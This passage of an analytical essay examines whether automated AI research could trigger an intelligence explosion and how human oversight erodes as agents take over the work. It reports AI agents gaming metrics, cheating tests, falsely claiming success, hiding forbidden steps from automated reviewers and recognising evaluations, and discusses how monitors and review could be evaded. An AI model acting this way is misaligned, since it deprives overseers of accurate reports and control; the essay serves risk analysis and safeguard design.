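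He thinks a bottleneck that weak would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The figures in the table imply that it would matter sooner. With 1,400 times the labour, progress is 37 times as fast when ρ = 0 but only 11 times as fast when ρ = −0.2.

Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, that would require progress to average about 10.5 times today's pace. A 5.7-fold limit on the speedup would rule this out. With ρ = −0.2, it would take about a thousand times today's labour, and more if ideas became harder to find along the way.

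### Compute or experiments?

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers run short of compute or of experiments. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, and twice as many if efficiency doubles. Davidson concludes that the number of experiments, which sceptics treat as fixed, would grow during a software-only explosion.

Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative enough. A laboratory that devotes 1 percent of its compute to each such experiment can run only a hundred, however efficient its algorithms become. Forethought answers that researchers may learn to predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller experiments. It also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run fewer near-frontier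 experiments because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

A broader objection to the strong bottleneck is that it implies much slower research in the past than the record shows. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and growth of 4.5-fold a year compounds to about 7 × 10⁷ over twelve years. If experiment compute kept pace, researchers twelve years ago had almost eight orders of magnitude less of it. If there was also a hundredth as much research labour, the formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights implies that research was more than ten million times slower than it is now, yet algorithms were improving quickly.

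Defenders of a strong bottleneck can answer that ideas were much easier to find then, or that small experiments were good enough because the best models were small. If the second answer is right, a useful experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow, and the formula should count experiments instead of FLOP.

The history also weakens one of Davidson's points. The ratio of compute to labour in AI research has changed about a millionfold, which gives forecasters a much wider range to extrapolate from than the twofold range in manufacturing data. If research labour grew a millionfold while the stock of chips stayed at today's level, compute per researcher would return to roughly what it was twelve years ago.

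### Evidence from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour directly. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period. If the laboratories responded by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute must be easy to substitute for labour.

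For an efficient laboratory, the formula implies that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They got σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With equal weights, 1,400 times the labour would then speed up research more than 400-fold, and there would be no limit.

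They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with them.

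The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute as it became cheaper, as they would if compute could easily replace people. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Laboratories still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

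The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same factor throughout, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be off. The estimate based on experiments is especially sensitive to such changes, because using a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

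Later figures show how uncertain the ratio is. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. It puts the figure at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. If research is defined this broadly, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on it as on final runs.

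These shares measure dollars. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation, because chips sit idle more often between small jobs. Even so, all three companies spent most of their research compute on experiments, though their totals ranged from $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai to $5 billion at OpenAI. They would not spend this way if a few more researchers could replace most of the experiments, at least at the prices they were paying.

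### The condition for an explosion

Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, by

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is total research effort, which comes from the production function, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work.

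Once AI can do everything a researcher does, the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips rises in proportion to A. More efficient algorithms mean more researchers, who improve the algorithms further. The table gives the condition for explosive growth in each case, with an example in which φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and compute has a weight of one half.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion | Value in the example | Explosion? |
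|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (labour's weight × λ) > 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4 | No |

The first condition means that λ/(1 − φ) must exceed 1. This fraction is essentially r, which Forethought gave about a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1 for software. Davidson's odds therefore depend on both research returns and the elasticity. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r must exceed 2.

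If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Ideas would have to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, and the history of research in other fields supports them. Progress could still speed up severalfold before approaching the limit.

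### If compute grows more slowly

Complete automation on a fixed stock of chips is an extreme case. Chip supply will probably keep growing, though more slowly than in recent years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this slower growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability.

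In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve because companies invest in compute for research. Both time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so they derived that the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If compute starts to double every year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they found that models would complete one-month tasks with 80 percent reliability about seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

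The model assumes there will be no software-only explosion, so its results are not evidence against one. They show how much a slowdown in chip supply would matter under that assumption.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale suggests another way for research to stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates it with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

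capability = min(A, T) × T

A better algorithm helps only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute. Automated researchers might then discover excellent methods and be unable to benefit from them. But AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that work at smaller scale.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, offers a way to check the strength of the loop without knowing the whole production function. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

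(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Capability here means the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The paper uses the link between ECI and training compute to estimate that the third number is about 6.5. The second number must then be at least about 0.15 (1/6.5), which means each additional ECI point has to make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

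Recent gains seem to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent per point

Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on the engineers' own impressions and labour is only one input to research. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would work out to 4.4 percent per point.

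This result is uncertain because it depends on two growth rates that may be out of date. The threefold figure for algorithmic progress covers pretraining up to 2024, and the paper also cites a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development. With the newer estimate, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The loop would then already be self-sustaining if the engineers' fourfold estimate were right, but not if the gain were only twofold. Research effort may also now be growing faster than the threefold a year used in the calculation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

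The loop could also be strong for some kinds of research and weak for others. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute used in training. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute but can't improve the other, the compute needed for training falls by about half and then stops falling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is most useful where it can check results easily. AI might become far better at mathematics and optimising code while improving only slowly at work that is harder to measure, such as choosing research directions.

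### Development cycles as a speed limit

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop like an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, an improvement in AI research ability can lead to a larger or smaller improvement in the next generation of models. The reproduction number is

R = (research gain from better AI × share of the gain that reaches the next model) / rate at which research gets harder

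When R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. Failed tests, slow human review and shortages of experiment compute can reduce the share of each gain that reaches the next model. Doing more research of the same kind speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that there is a self-amplifying loop, and such a loop may look like ordinary progress at first.

The time between generations also sets a maximum speed. However much research a laboratory does, an initial gain can grow at a rate of at most

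ln R / τ

where τ is the time an improvement takes to pass through development and begin helping with research. If R = 2 and τ is six months, the gain can at most double every six months. Laboratories can shorten the cycle by training smaller models or updating existing ones, but adding AI researchers doesn't raise this limit unless they shorten the cycle too.

In Burtsev's simulations, the time AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence depends heavily on the strength of feedback. Without feedback, it takes 72 years. Feedback with R always below 1 cuts this to 53 years, and progressively stronger feedback cuts it to 12 years, 2.7 years and less than six months. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and set the starting pace so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, so these figures are not forecasts. In every simulation, R eventually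 falls below 1 as the current approach runs out of improvements, though a new approach could start another period of acceleration.

The loop can also run across companies. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a later gain of 0.8 there and 0.3 at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because a gain of 1 at both leads to a later gain of 1.1 at each. Measurements at a single laboratory could miss this.

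### What laboratories report

The evidence from inside the laboratories is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) added that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

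If AI writes most of the code and progress stays steady, writing code was probably not what limited progress. The limit could be compute, human judgement or the growing difficulty of research, and Google's findings don't show which.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, gave a more enthusiastic account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that agents there now control part of the compute budget and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. The laboratory hasn't disclosed how large that part is. Kavukcuoglu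 also said full self-improvement was still far away.

The safety report and Kavukcuoglu's remarks can both be true. AI can contribute a lot to progress without raising the overall pace if the research has also become harder. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking about AI that assists scientists, which is a much weaker claim than self-sustaining acceleration. The safety report deserves more weight on the overall pace because it addressed that question directly, whereas Kavukcuoglu was promoting the company's progress in an interview.

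Some forecasters have become much more confident that acceleration is close. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

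Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is a good reason to expect capable automated researchers sooner, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. With 12 times today's labour, even the strongest bottleneck in the first table allows almost a twofold speedup, so Davidson and Epoch AI should both expect an early acceleration. They disagree about what happens when labour grows another hundredfold but compute does not.

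Laboratories could test this now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and notes that AI labour would make such a trial cheaper. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would be about AI research rather than American factories.

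### Designing chips and building plants

An improvement loop that runs short of compute might be able to get more. The simplest way is to earn money and buy more chips. This is already happening, but the cycle of earning and buying can accelerate by itself only if doubling the compute more than doubles the money available for the next round. AI spending also can't outgrow the world economy for long.

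AI can also improve the chips. Genewein and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved production chip circuits. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade.

Automated chip designers might speed up hardware progress, but conventional chips would then reach their energy-efficiency limit sooner. At the historical pace, they would reach it around 2038. If AI doubled that pace from 2027, they would reach it five or six years earlier. Faster design also wouldn't shorten manufacturing, and a wafer takes about three months to process on an advanced production line.

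Building more chip plants has no such technical ceiling. Forethought gave this loop the best odds of accelerating, but it is the slowest, because people or robots have to construct buildings, install machines and get the process working before a plant can make chips. A plant currently takes two to four years.

Burtsev's speed limit allows a rough comparison of the loops. Suppose R is 2 in every loop, so a gain can at most double with each cycle. For chips, the assumed cycle is the usual gap between Nvidia's recent generations.

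| Loop | Assumed cycle | Fastest growth of a gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Better chips | 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| More chip plants | 4 years | 1.2-fold |
| More chip plants, with much faster construction | 1 year | 2-fold |

The loops do differ in cycle length, although assuming the same R for each is a simplification. AI could shorten construction by planning better, finding faults sooner and directing robots. It would have to do so throughout the supply chain, because a new plant is of little use until other factories have made its equipment, memory and transformers. The most advanced plants also depend on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make.

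Slow growth in infrastructure could hold back even a very successful software loop. In one of its simulations, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that physical capacity grows by about 28 percent a year. If developers have twice the compute they need when they reach human-level AI, capacity must still grow 50-fold. That takes

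ln 50 / 0.25 ≈ 16 years

Burtsev assumes a growth rate far below the current one. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace the same increase would take a little over three years. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute required.

AI systems that began designing chip plants in 2027 could not expect chips from them before 2029 unless construction became much faster. Until then, the loop would have to rely on chips from plants that people had already planned, and on its own software improvements to get more out of those chips.

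## What changes when humans leave the loop

Even before new chip plants open, an improvement loop could take over most of the work people now do in AI research. Premise 4 is that this would make serious harm more likely. Whether that is true depends on what people in the loop contribute.

### Four functions of oversight

Human oversight of AI research has four functions:

- Understanding means that someone at the laboratory knows how it trained a model and why it believes the model is safe.
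- Review means checking a piece of work for faults before others build on it.
- Approval is the decision to go ahead, for example with a large training run.
- Halting is the ability to stop a run or withdraw a model that is already at work.

Detailed review goes first, because the time it takes grows with the amount of work. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

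Researchers' understanding of AI systems fades more slowly. They learn how a system works by building it and finding its faults, and Chan and colleagues warn that people who stop doing this lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. The loss is easy to miss because it causes no immediate failure.

Approving and halting training runs takes few people and little time, so a laboratory could leave both to humans after automating almost everything else. A manager can approve a run after reading a one-page summary. But a manager who doesn't understand the work has no good way of knowing when to refuse approval or stop a run.

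People may not leave the loop. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a workshop in July 2025, describe several ways automation could go. If some tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes, prove hard to automate, people stay closely involved and progress remains manageable. People also stay central if further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. But AI might take over more and more of the research until people are barely involved. Capabilities could then explode or level off early. A laboratory whose models levelled off would have lost most of its human oversight without any acceleration, so premise 4 can matter even if premise 3 is false.

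### More output than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much automated researchers would write. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they write about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read 6 × 10⁸ words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI compute, 3.3-fold a year, the ratio reaches about a million after four years.

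The assumed speed is high. It comes from a report on Nvidia's Blackwell chips running one model, and larger models would probably be slower. Even at 100 tokens a second, the agents would write a thousand times more than the people could read.

People may not need to read everything an automated laboratory produces. Much of it would be drafts and failed attempts, and no research director reads everything the staff write. But in a human laboratory at least the author understands each piece of work, whereas in an automated one nobody does until a person reviews it.

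Reviewers can read a random sample of pages, but they are more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If they read one page in 10,000, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing a bad habit that shows up on 10,000 pages, and only a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a falsified experiment described on a single page.

Laboratories can also have other models summarise the work and flag anything suspicious. Many of these monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Lermen points out that models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and that some researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. In a talk, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen adds that automated researchers might adopt such a method if it made them, say, 20 percent more efficient. They would then remove a means of oversight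 in the course of doing their job.

People also stop paying attention to a process that usually works, as psychologists have documented in other kinds of automation. False alarms make this worse, because someone who has investigated five of them is likely to dismiss the sixth. Even when an alarm is real, the reviewer still has to work out what caused the problem and how to fix it.

### Errors that pass to the next model

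A fault that reviewers miss may affect later models too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* how this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does research on making the next one safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment. If it indicates that the new agents are safe enough, the laboratory has them work on the following generation. If it is mistaken, unsafe agents will therefore be responsible for part of the next assessment.

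Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear answers. Others require judgements that people often get wrong, such as what a set of honesty tests implies about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Training agents on human feedback removes only the faults that human judges notice, so it doesn't solve this problem. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test see what the test is for.

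Current models make many cruder errors. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect catching them to get harder as agents take on work that is more difficult to check.

Passing a test proves less if the model recognises it as a test. In Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, which Lermen cites, the model mentioned being in a test in about 1 percent of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in about 29 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

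Most sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists long believed in an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because a laboratory could deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. This argument is strongest for systems that could cause irreversible harm. With weaker systems, a laboratory can see what goes wrong and correct it.

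### How small risks add up

Suppose each cycle, from one model to its successor, has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that automated checks miss. Nobody has measured this chance, so the figure is only for illustration. If p is the chance per cycle, the chance of at least one such flaw in n cycles is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 50 cycles, this comes to about 40 percent. If human reviewers catch four in five of these flaws, p falls to 0.2 percent and the total to about 10 percent. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a second, independent check that also catches four in five.

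| Cycles | No human review | Review catches four in five | Second, independent check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% | 18% |

More compute lets a laboratory complete more cycles in the same time. At one cycle every six months, 50 cycles take 25 years. A laboratory with enough chips and automated researchers to complete one a week would need less than a year. If it completed 500 cycles in the time that 50 used to take, its reviewers would have a tenth of the time for each cycle and would have to catch 98 percent of flaws to keep the total near 10 percent.

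More cycles don't always mean more risk. If each cycle changes the model a tenth as much and has a tenth of the chance of introducing a flaw, 500 cycles carry the same 40 percent risk as 50 larger ones. Extra compute raises the risk when the model changes more in total or each change gets less review.

The calculation also assumes that flaws in different cycles are independent. They may share a cause, such as a faulty safety test that the laboratory uses every time. In the extreme case, a faulty test is the only possible source of flaws. If the test has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the total risk then stays at 1 percent however many cycles there are.

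Shared causes do much more damage to the second check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents share weights, training data and methods, so a second AI reviewer may miss exactly the flaws the first one missed. The second review would then add nothing, and the 50-cycle figure would rise from 2 percent back to 10 percent.

Flaws may not be permanent either. If each later cycle has a 10 percent chance of finding and repairing an old flaw, then with four-in-five review, the current model will be flawed only about 2 percent of the time in the long run. But a flawed model also helps check its successors, which could make the next flaw harder to catch.

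### Fewer people to object

Noticing a problem helps only if someone acts on it. Many people work on a major model, and any of them can question a decision, refuse to take part, resign or tell a regulator. When companies automate this work, they remove these people for ordinary business reasons, without intending to silence them.

The more people who know about a bad decision, the more likely it is that someone will object effectively. If 100 people know and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is 23 percent. Colleagues tend to share opinions and fears, so the first figure is too optimistic, but a small group would still be easier to pressure or mislead.

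Unlike inherited errors, this problem arises even when the AI systems work perfectly. If the people in charge make a reckless or corrupt decision, reliable agents will carry it out more efficiently than reluctant employees would. A company could instruct its agents to report misconduct, but whoever controls their training could remove that instruction. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that checks on power in companies and governments work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else.

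### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from the wider industry and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said it would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only six interviewees mentioned the concentration of power. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

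Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected companies with models that can do AI research to keep them for internal use. Only a fifth expected a public release. Keeping the models internal would leave outsiders with less information and fewer chances to object.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see the systems up close but also work where such ideas are popular. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which were mostly about speed. Few participants thought recursive improvement was impossible, and only two clearly dismissed it.

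### What automated researchers can do alone

Experiments give a better idea of which human contributions are hard to replace. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests, in small open models. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged its general abilities.

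The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. Their best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, with the smallest share for flattery and the largest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. The comparison was uneven, though, because the agents could test and revise their methods many times and the researchers could not.

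The agents also did something close to a real step in the improvement loop. Using Claude Sonnet 5, they trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and it scored close to the released model on the ten problems.

People still chose the problems, validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The experimenters excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent) for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others had imitated the benchmark or hidden a forbidden step from the automated code reviewer. The figure includes only detected cheating. Another version of the paper has a title that makes the limits clearer, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

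Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test of whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the ratings differed by at least two points out of five.

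The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

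*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, had similar results. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four fields. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals were closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A busy reviewer may therefore mistake a well-written proposal for a promising one.

The evidence is mixed, since Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was better than experts at predicting which ideas would work. But the results so far suggest that people can hand measurable work to AI with little loss, provided the measurements are sound. People are harder to replace in deciding what to measure and which results to believe.

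### How good are human reviewers?

People miss a lot too, and one researcher's opinion of an ordinary pair of proposals is a poor guide to another's. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed on only 53 percent of preferences before discussion and 68 percent afterwards when they felt confident. The 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose partly because their scores differed clearly.

Even people who know the subject well can miss problems in an automated experiment. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes one in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. Later analysis of the logs revealed the gaming.

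This weakens premise 4. If human review caught one serious flaw in five instead of four in five, it would lower the 50-cycle risk only from 40 percent to 33 percent. Defenders of the premise can reply that people and AI reviewers miss different flaws, so even a mediocre human check may catch something that ten copies of the same model would miss. That seems right, but it supports using people where their judgement differs most from the models', rather than having them read as much as possible.

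### Using compute for checking

Laboratories can also use compute for oversight. A laboratory that always uses a tenth of its compute for checking keeps the same ratio of checking to research as it grows, while the share of its work that people can read shrinks. Automated checking is also cheap. The agents that worked on alignment failures cost about $4 an hour, while the experimenters paid people $150 an hour.

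Automated researchers could also improve the checks. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using these researchers to run many experiments on monitoring, transparency and detecting hidden goals. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that human researchers are few and slow. If making advanced AI safe takes a lot of work in a short time, people may not manage it without automated help, unless developers hold back their most capable systems.

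Lermen doubts that safety research will keep up with capability research. Capability research has clear scores, and a model can't fake a correct solution to a hard problem. On one coding benchmark, the best models went from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. Safety researchers don't even agree on how to define some of the properties they want, such as a model's willingness to accept correction. An audience member at Lermen's talk objected that safety research has far fewer people, so the same amount of AI help might speed it up more. Lermen replied that companies would probably devote most of their compute to capabilities anyway, because that is more profitable.

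That reply concerns how companies choose to spend their compute, and they could choose differently. The difficulty of measuring safety is more fundamental, because extra compute lets a laboratory run a good test more often but can't fix a misleading one.

### Keeping the important approvals

A laboratory could let AI do nearly all the research and still reserve a few decisions for people. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated researcher that works under human supervision. This approach is practical because the number of human approvals doesn't have to grow with the number of tokens the AI processes. For example, large training runs take months and tie up many chips, so even a highly automated laboratory would start only a few a year, and people could spend weeks examining each one.

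A laboratory that requires human approval for large training runs could still improve a model through many small updates that don't need approval. And if AI systems write the reports that the approvers read, the approvers depend on the systems they are supposed to control. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported cases of its agents acting against human oversight, so a laboratory can't assume that the reports are honest.

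Toner and colleagues also expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they regret the loss of oversight. A fixed rule is at least harder to weaken than a general promise to be careful. One former frontier researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called such rules "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The participants disagreed about whether fixed limits were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency.

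### Minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists four safeguards that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts. The paper ties these safeguards to two thresholds, intended as deadlines for preparation rather than automatic triggers.

A laboratory reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, they say, it should:

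- understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, without relying on AI to judge the evidence unless it has strong reasons to trust that AI;
- be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, and have a plan for restricting them or shutting them down.

If agents more than double what each employee produces, removing them cuts output by more than half, which is probably worse than losing half the staff. Some laboratories may already have reached this threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high, but even a twofold gain would put the company at about the threshold.

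The second threshold concerns agents that could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little compute and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills to help them. By then, developers should:

- tell their government promptly about any potentially catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use only internally;
- have enough security to stop outsiders, employees or the AI systems themselves from stealing the software.

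These safeguards protect understanding and halting fairly directly. Telling the government also lets officials object in place of some of the people inside the company who might have done so. The first safeguard is the hardest to verify, because a company can keep complete records that nobody there understands. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. An auditor could ask staff to explain a safety decision without help from the model.

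### How much depends on compute

Premise 4 doesn't require vast compute. The 10¹² tokens a day in Lermen's estimate are less than a third of what the chips in Davidson's workforce example could produce, and OpenAI already has more chips than that example assumes. A laboratory can already generate far more research than its staff can read. It can also lose expertise or sideline potential objectors without adding compute.

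Clymer and colleagues define their second threshold by the compute the agents need, which must be less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. For a training run like Grok 4's, that limit would be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than a nine-month run at Microsoft's Fairwater site could deliver by the end of 2027. This is a lot by today's standards but well within trend compute.

More compute makes some of the dangers worse. It puts more agents under each human reviewer and can produce more change between reviews. It may also make the resulting systems more capable, so an undetected flaw does more damage.

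However, a shortage of compute also carries a risk, because it gives a laboratory a reason to move chips from checking research to doing it. With abundant chips, checking properly would mean giving up less research, although competition might still tempt the laboratory to use them all for research.

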